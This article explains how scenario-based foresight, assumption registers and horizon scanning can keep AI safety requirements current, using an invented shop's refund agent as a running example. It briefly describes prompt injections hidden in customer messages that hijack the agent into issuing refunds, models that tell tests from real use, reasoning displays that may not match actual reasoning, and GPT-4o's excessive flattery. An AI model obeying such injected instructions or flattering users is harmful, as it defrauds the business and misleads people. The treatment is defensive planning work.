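# Scenario-based foresight for AI safety: anticipating new technology and updating safety requirements

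## What scenario-based foresight is and why safety requirements go out of date

Scenario-based foresight is a way of planning for a future that nobody can predict well. Planners write several scenarios, each a coherent description of one way the future could go, and check whether a plan would work in all of them. Armies, oil companies and governments have planned this way since the 1950s. In AI safety, the plan being tested is often a safety requirement, which is a condition that a system or its operator must meet for the system's use to count as acceptably safe. Every safety requirement depends on assumptions about the technology around the system. When that technology changes, the requirement can become inadequate even if the system hasn't changed.

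### A voice check that stopped being safe

Take an invented online shop. It runs an AI agent, meaning an AI system that acts with little human oversight, which reads customers' messages and issues refunds. The shop has three safety requirements:

- (A) The shop identifies callers by voice.
- (B) Instructions hidden in customers' messages, which can hijack an agent, succeed in at most 1 of 100 test attacks.
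- (C) A person, who can check 60 cases a day, approves every refund above 200 euros.

Real banks have requirements like Requirement A. *What is Voice ID?*, a customer page from the Irish bank AIB, describes how a caller repeats the phrase "My Voice is my Password" and the bank stores a voiceprint. On later calls, software compares the live voice with the voiceprint and produces a score. Suppose the invented shop bought such a check some years ago and found that it let through one stranger in 10,000. The software still runs exactly as it did then, but a stranger with a recording of a customer can now produce that customer's voice.

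In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a speaker-verification model of a current design and set it so strictly that it accepted the wrong human speaker only 0.01% of the time. They then cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three open-source tools, using 20 minutes of recorded speech per person. The clones passed the check in 43%, 56% and 83% of attempts, depending on the tool. The abstract refers to commercial systems, but the team trained the tested model itself, so these percentages do not carry over to any particular bank's product. Voice cloning is also worryingly cheap and quick, whatever product it is used against. One commercial service clones a voice for about $0.73, and the open-source tools need between ten minutes and two hours of training per speaker.

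The 0.01% measurement is still correct for people who use their own voices to impersonate someone else. But the shop's test relied on the assumption that attackers would keep using their own voices.

Adding a detector for synthetic speech may not solve the problem, because detectors can be much less accurate on speech from systems they weren't trained on. When set to miss fakes as often as it rejected real speech, a detector tested by Hong and colleagues had an error rate of 0.83% on clones from the tools it had trained on and 24.84% on a small test set with speech from eight other systems. A shop that buys the detector therefore replaces one assumption with another, that attackers will keep to tools the vendor has already seen. Human listeners are also unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), cites a study in which people mistook AI voice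 clones for the real speaker in 80% of cases.

American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* reports that banks are rethinking how far they can rely on voice and face checks, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that AI had "fully defeated" voiceprint authentication. The figures above don't support "fully", though a caller who fails can try again. Thieves used AI impersonation to take €95 million from the Italian bank Fideuram, as McConvey reported in *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* (2026). That case is evidence of how much impersonation can earn, but the thieves did not necessarily beat a voiceprint check.

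The shop's other two requirements are vulnerable in the same way. Requirement B could fail against kinds of hidden instruction that the test doesn't include, and requirement C could fail on a day with more than 60 large refunds.

### Three answers to one question

Foresight includes several methods that people easily confuse. The quickest way to tell them apart is to apply each one to the question of what AI will be able to do in 2030.

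A forecast is a statement of how likely an event is, or when it will happen, that someone can later score against the facts. Bengio and colleagues report that experts saw a 50% chance that by 2030 AI models would solve 75% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these famous mathematics problems carries a million-dollar prize. A single forecast like this is hard to mark right or wrong, because a 60% chance that it happens leaves a 40% chance that it doesn't. Scoring works better over many forecasts from the same people.

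A scenario writer describes several possible futures without predicting which will happen, so that people can test their plans against each one. For example, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has four scenarios for AI in 2030, ranging from stalled progress to rapid acceleration.

Horizon scanning is a regular, organised search for early signs of developments that could matter later. It produces a list of things already happening, not a description of 2030. The $0.73 voice clone belongs on that list. So does the observation in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) that new AI models had abruptly raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1000%.

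Problems arise when people read a scenario as a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the expert panel, wrote three scenarios for 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid progress). These descriptions are too broad for any fact to settle which one came true, so the institute asked its experts to predict what share of the panel would pick each one at the end of 2030. The average expert expected 23% to pick "rapid" and 28% to pick "slow" (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). The institute also presented the 23% as the probability of rapid progress. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), correctly objected that a share of votes is not a probability. An expert who is almost certain that progress will be moderate could still expect 25% of the panel to pick "rapid".

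### Deep uncertainty, and scenarios without probabilities

Planners speak of deep uncertainty when people cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes. Uncertainty about AI is deep in this sense, unlike uncertainty about a roulette wheel, where everyone agrees on the odds. Murphy and colleagues found that, across all their questions, disagreement between experts made up roughly half of the variation in forecasts, and experts' doubts about their own answers made up the other half.

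The estimates also change over time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review, reports that researchers' median date for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals people at nearly all mental tasks, was 2061 in a survey published in 2018 and 2047 in one from 2023. The review leaves open whether the experts had learned from recent progress or were following an old habit of predicting that it would arrive in 15 to 25 years.

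Some planners don't give scenarios probabilities. A scenario is a detailed story, and each added detail makes it more convincing to read but less likely to come true as written. Planners also worry that managers who see "60%" beside one scenario tend to plan for that one and forget the rest, which defeats the purpose of writing several.

Scenarios without probabilities are hard to use for setting priorities. An organization that can afford only one new safeguard this year has to rank its dangers somehow, and readers who get no numbers will supply their own, which nobody can check. One solution is to forecast what would follow from a scenario without estimating how likely the scenario itself is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. For 2030,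 the median expert said 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Both numbers are guesses about an event without precedent, but a planner can still learn from the gap between them that the speed of progress matters a great deal, even without knowing how fast progress will be.

### From nuclear war to AI policy

Herman Kahn brought scenarios into planning in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. He studied nuclear war, a subject with almost no data, and wrote out step by step how such a war could begin and what each side might do next. He wanted officers and officials to think through decisions they would otherwise face for the first time in a crisis.

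The oil company Shell made the method famous in business. In 1972 its planners, among them Pierre Wack, showed senior managers scenarios that included a sharp rise in the oil price, when most of the industry expected steady growth. The oil crisis came in October 1973, and the price roughly quadrupled within months. By most accounts Shell adjusted faster than its rivals, but those accounts draw heavily on the recollections of Shell's own planners, and we can't test how Shell would have done without the scenarios.

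Scenarios became common in AI policy from 2023, when the British government published a set for its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed techniques that AI companies could borrow from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They class scenario analysis as a way to identify risks by reasoning forward from a development to the harm it could cause. They recommend it, though less strongly than structured polling of experts, and warn that none of the borrowed techniques will be enough for catastrophic risks. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* presented the OECD's scenarios alongside expert forecasts. Independent groups also write scenarios. In July 2026, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, noted a new one from the AI Futures Project, "AI 2040: Plan A".

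### The evidence dilemma

One reason to plan for imagined futures instead of waiting for facts is what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that are ineffective or even harmful. If they wait for proof, the harm may happen before they act.

Evidence is slow to arrive because developers keep much of what they know private and tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in use. Major laws take years to write, while the best systems improve from month to month. The available evidence also goes out of date quickly. When FrontierMath came out in 2024, the best AI systems solved under 2% of its problems. Bengio and colleagues, drawing on work published before December 2025, reported that one model solved about 25%.

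The invented shop faces the same choice on a small scale. It can replace the voice check now, which means paying for the change and annoying customers before any thief has called. Or it can wait for proof that the change is needed, but by then it will have paid refunds to thieves. The shop can easily undo an early change, since dropping an extra login step takes an afternoon. A law is harder to reverse, so the case for acting early is weaker and depends more on the size of the possible harm. In both cases, foresight lets people agree beforehand on how much evidence will be enough to act, although they still face the dilemma.

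### Some terms from AI

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers measure them with capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software. A good result shows that the model has the ability, but a poor result is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because performance depends on the exact prompt and examples. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

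Training compute is the computing power used to make a model, and inference compute is what the model uses to answer questions. Most past gains came from larger training runs, but developers now also improve results by letting a finished model work longer on each question. Some safety requirements apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Bengio and colleagues point out that extra inference compute may make these thresholds less effective, because a model can become more capable without its training compute crossing them.

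Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Developers cannot recall these models after release, and users can remove their safeguards. Casper and Mindermann estimate that open-weight models trail frontier models by 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. A planner can use that gap as a first estimate of the lead time, the time between a warning and a requirement's failure. If a frontier model shows an ability that would break requirement B, attackers may be running a model with the same ability on their own machines within a year. This estimate doesn't work for tools that were open from the start, as the three voice cloners were.

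### The order of work

The work runs in seven steps, with the shop's voice check as the example.

1. Record the assumptions. The shop writes an assumption register, a list of what each requirement takes for granted about technology, users and attackers. One entry for requirement A reads: only the customer can produce the customer's voice.
2. Scan for developments that threaten an entry, such as cheaper cloning.
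3. Build scenarios by combining critical uncertainties, which are factors that strongly shape the future and whose outcome is unknown. For the shop these might be the price of a convincing fake and the quality of detectors.
4. Forecast the parts that allow it. "Will a free tool clone a voice from five seconds of speech by next June?" is a question that someone can score.
5. Run a stress test, which means checking whether the requirement still works in each scenario.
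6. Choose signposts and triggers. A signpost is a measurable sign that shows whether an assumption still holds, for instance the share of freshly made clones that pass the shop's own check. A trigger is the value at which an action agreed in advance begins, say 1 in 100.
7. Revise the requirement when the trigger is reached or the stress test fails. If the shop now sends a code to the customer's phone, it depends on thieves not controlling that phone, and this assumption goes into the register.

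## Recording what each safety requirement assumes about technology

People rarely write down the assumptions they take most for granted, so an assumption register is likely to miss them. In the late 1980s, RAND researchers developed a method for finding these assumptions while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. The Army's planners had been extending current trends into a single likely future, which was reasonable while the Cold War kept the world fairly predictable, but much less so once the Soviet bloc collapsed.

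### Assumption-based planning

Assumption-based planning starts from an existing plan and works backwards to what must be true for the plan to make sense. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) define an assumption as any claim about the future that underlies what an organisation does or plans to do, even if everyone regards the claim as a fact.

Planners first list these claims by going through the choices in the plan and asking what would make each one right. "We will stress offensive operations" is useful to examine because an army could sensibly choose otherwise. A promise to train excellent soldiers is much less useful, since hardly any army would plan for bad ones. If the invented shop asks why it chose voices over passwords, it will find that it assumed voices are hard to copy.

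Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions in a draft of Army doctrine, but the draft stated only 15. Of the examples they published, they thought only the unstated ones were arguably important.

The second step is to mark the assumptions that are important and could fail. An assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly without it. "The Army will fight combined with the forces of other nations" was unimportant, because the doctrine would work just as well if the Army fought alone. The assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective was important, because the doctrine depended on them. Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), calls such assumptions "load-bearing".

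An assumption is vulnerable if something plausible could break it before the planning period ends. The period needs an end date, since almost any assumption will fail eventually. To find plausible changes, Dewar and colleagues asked 16 people at RAND, nearly half of them serving officers, to imagine that they had slept for 30 years. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army's role had become. Their questions showed which changes they thought possible, and nobody had to predict one. The shop's staff could imagine waking in 2029 and list what they would ask before trusting the voice check again. Outsiders are especially useful for finding plausible changes, whereas listing the assumptions takes people who know the organisation well.

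After choosing signposts for the vulnerable assumptions, planners choose shaping actions, which protect an assumption, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. In Dewar's example, someone plans to drive to a restaurant in an unreliable car. Having the car repaired is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour beforehand whether their car is free is a hedging action.

Hedging matters most when the planner has little control. Shell once considered building a very expensive gas platform whose profits depended on high gas prices. Its planners saw that better relations between the Soviet Union and the West could bring cheap Soviet gas into Europe. Shell could do little about that, so it worked to make the platform cheaper.

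Nobody can take every precaution at once, but some can wait. Dewar and colleagues recommend considering an action now if any warning would come too late to carry it out, or if there would be no warning and the action is slow.

The evidence that the method works is thin. Dewar and colleagues admit that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method, so they rely instead on whether planners find it useful. Dewar describes a manufacturer whose plans in late 2000 appeared to assume that the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was surprised to hear this but agreed to consider a downturn. The market fell before the company had finished doing so, and identifying the assumption did little good.

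### How outside technology changes a deployed system

Even the assumption that an AI system has stayed the same needs checking, because people can make a model considerably more capable without retraining it from scratch. They can give it tools, better prompts or a scaffold, which is software around the model that organises its work.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to measure such improvements on one scale in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores 60% on a test, and a new technique raises its score to 70%. They estimated the training compute, C′, that a model would have needed to reach 70% without the technique, and called the ratio C′/C the compute-equivalent gain. In one case, a small model wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem and a second model picked the best. Together, the two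 models outperformed a model trained with about 26 times as much compute.

Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Any extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures are rough because the results came from other people's papers, which may have used tests that favored their techniques. A very large estimated gain can also mean that extra training compute barely helps on that test.

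The models in that study are now old, but the effect has persisted. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had stronger models build scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. The test questions were about what characters in a story know, believe or want. The best scaffold raised the weaker model's average accuracy from 49% to 91% without changing the model. Most of the improvement came from moving unreliable reasoning into ordinary code, sorting questions by type and enforcing a strict answer format. The setting was favourable because the builders could practise on 5% of the questions with the answers supplied, but an attacker with one fixed target can practise too.

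Coding tests show a similar effect. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites one test in which an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, solved 33% of the problems when its testers made little effort to bring out its abilities and 62.2% when they made more effort.

Extra inference compute can also raise a model's performance. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models much larger budgets of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The results depended heavily on the task:

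| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems, and gains on them varied widely between models. The hacking results are more worrying because all ten models were still improving on the 71 exercises at the largest budget, 50 million tokens, so the test did not show their limit.

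The two effects are hard to separate. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), the scaffolds that scored higher on a set of puzzles also cost more to run. Extra compute may explain part of the improvement, but a more successful agent also gets further and so has more work to do.

This matters for requirement B, under which at most 1 in 100 test attacks may succeed. Suppose a thief's AI sends the shop 100 messages with hidden instructions, and each has an independent 1% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, and the thief may do better by learning from failures, since the thief can see whether each attempt produced a refund. McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated attempts raised models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right,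 and by 9.3 points when they weren't.

Because people can find new techniques after a model has been tested, Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer", meaning that safeguards should start before a model reaches the level considered dangerous.

Bengio and colleagues report, citing AI companies' own security analyses, that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in cyberattacks. According to Casper and Mindermann, careful filtering of training data is currently the safeguard that attackers find hardest to remove from open-weight models. Open-weight models soon catch up with frontier ones, so a requirement that is adequate only because few people have access to a capability needs an expiry date.

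AI agents are also starting to use systems designed for people. Casper and Mindermann describe OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and its offshoots as the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. They call for ways to identify agents and trace their actions. An honest customer might soon have an AI assistant phone the shop in a synthetic voice. If the shop has bought a detector to block synthetic speech, it will turn that customer away.

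Agents could also make requirement C ineffective without any fraud, by making claims so easy to file that reviewers get too many. A reviewer who checks 60 cases in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. With 120 cases, the reviewer has four minutes for each and may start approving refunds without reading the claims. A person would still approve every large refund, as requirement C specifies, but the approval would do very little to check whether the refund was justified.

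### Old software in 2026

Anyone who runs old software relies on its flaws being slow and expensive to find. AI has weakened that assumption, including for programs that nobody has touched in years.

Security researchers record known flaws in a public catalogue called CVE. VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, counted more than 48,000 new entries in 2025. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reported that by the middle of 2026, entries were running 46% above the forecast by FIRST, an association of security teams. FIRST by then expected about 66,000 for the year. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reported that the count had passed 100,000 by mid-November, far above that figure.

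Besides AI, FIRST's *Vulnerability Forecast Update* (2026) cites two other causes, the growing amount of software and open-source projects receiving attention for the first time.

Repairs have also increased, but unevenly. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). Other software has a backlog. In a public ledger of flaws found by the AI company Anthropic's models, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026).

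The number of flaws used in attacks has grown much more slowly than the number discovered. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) uses VulnCheck's data to compare the first half of 2026 with the previous six months. Recorded flaws rose by 45%, while flaws newly known to have been used in attacks rose by 10%, to 495. Those 495 equal 1.4% of the flaws recorded in the same period, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Attackers had exploited a similar share of the flaws found with AI (14 of 1,061, or 1.3%).

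Discovering more software flaws need not lead to more attacks. The flaws existed before anyone recorded them, and defenders who find one first can repair it before it does harm. Many flaws are in programs that few people use, or are difficult to turn into a working attack. An attacker who already has a reliable way in gains little from another hundred. Attackers also have limited time and prefer widely used targets. A third of the newly exploited flaws were in content management systems, which run many websites.

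The 1.4% compares newly exploited flaws of any age with newly recorded ones, so it is not the chance that a flaw recorded in 2026 will be exploited. In the full report, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), 148 of the 495 exploited flaws had been public for more than a year. Many of this year's flaws could likewise first be attacked in 2027 or later, as Garrity acknowledges. The percentage also falls whenever discoveries rise faster than attacks, even if attacks are rising. If it held steady while the number of recorded flaws roughly doubled, the number of exploited flaws would roughly double too, from about 670 (1.4% of 48,000) to 1,400 (1.4% of 100,000).

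The timing is a better reason for concern. Among exploited flaws, the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. At the 2025 pace, a company's 90-day deadline for installing every repair would have come before the first known attack for more than half of the exploited flaws, but now it would come too late for more than half, even with the same deadline and the same software. Garrity notes that the American cybersecurity agency CISA now recommends repairing the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days.

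Garrity concludes that the danger from AI-found flaws has been real but modest so far, and that some of the warnings were overhyped. That is a fair reading of the data, which end in June. The lesson for a register is to record two assumptions separately. The assumption that flaws are slow to find has failed, but the assumption that there will be enough time to repair them before attackers exploit them still holds for some flaws, with a smaller margin.

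### The shop's assumption register

The invented shop can now write its register. The last column gives the shop something to measure for each assumption.

| Requirement | Assumption | What would break it | How the shop would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: voice check | Only the customer can produce the customer's voice | Cheap and convincing voice cloning | Staff regularly clone volunteers' voices and try them on the check |
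| A: voice check | Honest customers phone in person | AI assistants that make calls for their owners | More rejected callers turn out to be genuine |
| B: hidden instructions | The test attacks resemble real ones | A new kind of attack, such as instructions hidden in a photo | Newly published attacks succeed more often than the old test set |
| B: hidden instructions | An attacker makes only a few attempts | AI that writes and improves attacks automatically | Bursts of similar messages from new accounts |
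| B: hidden instructions | The agent is the one that the shop tested | A supplier's update, or a new tool for the agent | A log of every change to the model, prompts and tools |
| B: hidden instructions | Messages are the only way to manipulate refunds | A newly found flaw in the shop's software | New CVE entries match the shop's list of installed programs |
| C: human approval | At most 60 refunds above 200 euros need checking each day | Customers' agents that file claims in bulk | The daily number of cases and the minutes spent on each |
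| C: human approval | Serious fraud involves single refunds above 200 euros | Agents that split a large fraud into many small claims | Total refunds per customer and delivery address |
| C: human approval | The reviewer can recognise false evidence | AI-made photos of damaged goods | The reviewer misses more of the fakes that colleagues slip in |

If the list grows too long, Dewar and colleagues suggest ranking the entries by importance multiplied by the probability of failure. The assumption in the first row would rank highest. Because cloned voices did so well against the speaker check in Hong and colleagues' experiment, the shop should treat this assumption as already broken until its own test shows otherwise.

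The shop can do almost nothing to stop voice cloning, so it needs a hedge. It could collect customers' phone numbers so that it can send login codes if it has to drop the voice check. The shop should start now, because collecting the numbers could take months, while a thief can clone a voice in hours.

The limit of 60 cases is easier to protect. The shop can shape demand by asking for a photo and an order number with each claim, which would discourage careless bulk filing, though perhaps not for long. As a hedge, it can decide in advance that any case the reviewer doesn't reach that day will wait until the next. Customers would get their money later, but the reviewer would still have eight minutes for each case.

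Before using the register, the shop should show it to someone who didn't help write it. Dewar recommends presenting such a list as all the load-bearing assumptions its writers could think of, because a newcomer will often notice an assumption that was too obvious for them to write down.

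## Scanning for technologies that could break an assumption

An assumption register is only useful if somebody regularly checks whether its entries still hold. Horizon scanning finds the new developments to check them against. Far more happens in AI each week than anyone can investigate, and very little of it affects any particular safety requirement. The people scanning therefore have to discard most of what they find, and they risk discarding a development that breaks an assumption.

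### From news to a short list

Scanners collect signals, which are events or pieces of data that may point to a larger change. In *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases*, Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues (2025) call a signal weak when it is unclear what change it indicates or how large that change might be. One odd result may be an error, so scanners look for other evidence before they treat it as a sign of change.

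The invented shop could run a scan like this every three months:

1. Choose sources, such as research on voice cloning, security bulletins, banks' fraud reports, the price lists of cloning services and the shop's own record of rejected callers.
2. Collect signals, each as a short note with a date and a link.
3. Remove duplicates. Fifty articles about one cloning tool are one signal, although they can easily feel like fifty.
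4. Score each signal for impact, likelihood and novelty.
5. Discuss the signals on which the scorers disagree.
6. Assign each survivor to an assumption in the register.

A well-known technology can still break an assumption if nobody has connected the two. Voice cloning has been in the news for years, and the shop still has its voice check. Scanners usually look for subjects that few people have noticed, because everyone else is already working on the famous ones. The shop should instead score how new a signal is to its register, even if the technology is already well known.

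The shop could also start from the register and search for anything that might break each assumption in it. A committee of the US National Academies took this approach to aviation, looking for changes that put pressure on existing hazard controls or undermine the assumptions behind them. This kind of search is quick, and each result already corresponds to an entry in the register, but it cannot find threats to assumptions that nobody wrote down.

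An open search can find technologies that could break an assumption, but it also brings in a lot of material with no obvious use. *AI Horizon Scanning* (2024) is an open scan by volunteers who were drafting a technical standard for AI safeguards. Much of it covers chip releases and the stock-market value of AI companies, which are hard to connect to any particular safeguard. The scan also covers OpenAI's o1, then a new model that spent extra inference compute on reasoning before it answered. The volunteers warned that the reasoning such a model displays might differ from the reasoning it used, which anyone planning to supervise a model by reading its reasoning would have needed to know.

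The shop should probably spend most of its time on the list and some on open reading. If an important signal fits no entry, someone should ask whether the register is missing one.

### Scoring in rounds

When people score signals together in a meeting, the most senior or most confident person can easily sway the rest. The Delphi method, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, reduces this problem. Experts score anonymously, see how the group scored and why, and then score again.

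*A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) describes a scan of this type run from Cambridge. Each of 27 participants proposed two to five issues. To keep the issues comparable, the organisers circulated one example at five levels of detail and asked for the middle level, because broad subjects tend to score higher than specific ones but are too vague to act on. For the shop, "Free tools can clone a voice from a few seconds of speech" is about the right level, while "AI fraud" would be too broad and the latest version of one cloning tool too narrow.

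After the organisers merged duplicates, 70 issues remained. Participants scored each from 1 to 1,000 for its plausibility, novelty and likely effect on society, and noted whether they had heard of it before. Some people score more generously than others, so the organisers converted each score to a Z-score by subtracting that person's average score and dividing by the standard deviation of that person's scores. For example, if one person gives three issues 900, 800 and 700 points and another gives them 500, 300 and 100, both sets become 1, 0 and −1, so both people have the same influence on the ranking.

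Participants could keep issues that were about to be eliminated, and 34 issues went to a workshop. Two or three people had investigated each issue beforehand, and they generally weren't experts on it and hadn't proposed it. After the discussion, everyone scored the issues again in private, and the group settled on 20.

One of the 20 was a failing assumption of the kind that belongs in a register. Safety rules for dangerous microbes work from lists of named species and strains, so they assume the name indicates the danger. Engineers can now combine parts of several viruses into a virus that matches no name on the lists. Wintle and colleagues suggested adding descriptions of what makes an organism dangerous.

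Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, repeated the exercise with 38 people, who cut 83 issues to 41 and then to 20. The new list differed substantially from the old one. Research had advanced in three years, but the organisers had also widened the definition of bioengineering, and half the participants were new. A scan's results depend heavily on who takes part, even when the organisers process the scores carefully.

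The 2017 group also misjudged timing. It expected adaptable "platform" technologies for fighting pandemics to matter most after more than ten years, but Kemp and colleagues report that developers were already testing COVID-19 vaccines built on such platforms by May 2020. The group had picked the right technology, but a planner who relied on its date would have badly overestimated the lead time.

Kemp and colleagues cite a review that found a long-running Delphi exercise on health accurate on 14 of 18 issues. They also cite conservation scans that identified microplastics and cultivated meat about six years before the public took notice. The conservation examples are successes picked out afterwards, with no count of the listed issues that never became important. Kemp and colleagues also acknowledge the criticism that the procedure can make people too confident in judgements that are still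 subjective.

### Aviation's list of coming changes

Aviation has a longer record of this kind of scanning. In 1999 European aviation authorities set up the Future Aviation Safety Team, a small international group that keeps a public list of changes that could affect flight safety. Each entry describes only the change, such as the growth of low-cost airlines. The team then asks what hazards the change could create, especially in combination with other changes.

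About 90 aviation professionals ranked the list and put reliance on automation first. *Aviation Safety Concerns for the Future* (Smith, Roelen and den Hertog, 2016), by three members of the team, describes how the team followed this up in 2004 by identifying 286 possible hazards and choosing 21 as priorities. Drawing on a survey of more than 190 pilots, the team warned that crews would lose practice in flying by hand and would come under stress when they didn't understand what the automation was doing. The warning was not enough to prevent five fatal accidents between 2009 and 2014 in which, according to the paper, automation surprised the pilots. In one of them, in 2009, a faulty altimeter caused the automatic throttle of a Turkish Airlines jet to cut power without the crew realising.

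The team also checked its list against 247 fatal accidents from 2004 to 2014, and linked 178 of them (72%) to at least one listed change. Smith and colleagues conclude that the changes were "directly implicated" in most of the accidents. This is too strong, since they also state that a link doesn't necessarily mean the change contributed. Broad entries are easy to link to almost any accident, and the entry linked to the most, 48, was "socio-economic and political crises affecting aviation". Low-cost airlines came next with 44, but that count means little unless we know how many flights those airlines made safely.

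Only 43 of the 120 changes on the list matched an accident. The other 77 were not necessarily false alarms, since some may describe dangers that are still to come or that somebody prevented. A successful warning is therefore hard to tell from a false alarm when someone later evaluates the scan.

The team no longer has a formal mandate, but its former members continue the work with support from NASA and the Dutch aerospace centre NLR. Smith and colleagues stress that someone has to prepare the people who will receive a warning and follow up on the problems it raises. In the shop, each assumption should have a named person who must respond when a signal arrives.

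### How official bodies scan

Britain's product regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards, used a more formal scoring system for its *Horizon Scan 1.0* (2024). Its staff and the engineering firm Arup scored 71 technologies from 1 to 5 on each of five measures: relevance to the regulator's duties, scale, harm, benefits and closeness to market. A panel then checked the scores and removed "human augmentation", which had scored artificially high because it was many technologies under one name.

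The regulator counted harm double. The weights then add up to 6, so the harm score is multiplied by 5 × 2/6, or about 1.67, and each of the others by 5 × 1/6, or about 0.83. Weighting makes the priorities visible and easy to change, but it can't account for harms the score doesn't measure. The harm score covered physical dangers such as burns, sharp edges and electric shocks. Reviewers described financial and psychological harm but didn't score it. That is understandable for a regulator of toys and appliances, but voice cloning and emotional dependence on a chatbot would both get low harm scores. The shop would have to score lost money.

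Article 90 of the EU AI Act lets a panel of independent scientists send a "qualified alert" to the European Commission's AI Office. The panel can do this if it suspects that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that the model meets the law's conditions for "systemic risk". An alert must identify a model and give reasons, so it is better suited to reporting a dangerous new model than a gradual change in what criminals can buy.

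The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models itself, which can reveal a dangerous ability before it becomes widely available. It also funds outside research, and it partly paid for one project that looked for warnings in sources very different from model tests.

### Emotional dependence on ChatGPT

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, dated December 2022 to November 2025. Software grouped the posts into topics without predefined categories, and a language model named the topics. The study then removed the uninformative topics and tracked how often each of the other 86 came up.

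Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy grew from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about feeling attached to it rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both trends turned upwards around 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. Dai and colleagues don't claim that GPT-4o caused the rise, because OpenAI introduced other features at about the same time.

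They then replayed the posts day by day to find out how early a watcher could have noticed. Checking the data every day normally produces a false alarm eventually, so they used a test that works like a bet. A gambler starts with 1 euro and bets each day that a topic's share of posts is more than 5% above its earlier average. If it isn't, the gambler can't expect to profit, and the chance of ever reaching 10 euros is at most 1 in 10. The test raises an alert when the gambler reaches 10 euros. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at most 1 in 10 while watching several topics, the target rises in proportion to their number, to 30 euros for three topics and 640 for 64.

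With three topics under watch, the therapy alert came on 29 October 2024. Widespread public debate began nearly six months later, in April 2025, after OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. The length of the lead depends on what counts as public knowledge, because The Washington Post had published an article on chatbots and therapy four days before the alert, and OpenAI had discussed emotional reliance in its GPT-4o safety document in August 2024. The alert would have added evidence of a measured increase to press coverage that relied mostly on personal stories.

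The test also relied on hindsight, because Dai and colleagues chose the therapy topic by hand, already knowing it had become important. Someone watching all 64 topics in that version of the system would have received the alert on 17 December, still about four months early. A version trained only on the first 16 weeks of posts never raised an alert, because it captured the topic too poorly.

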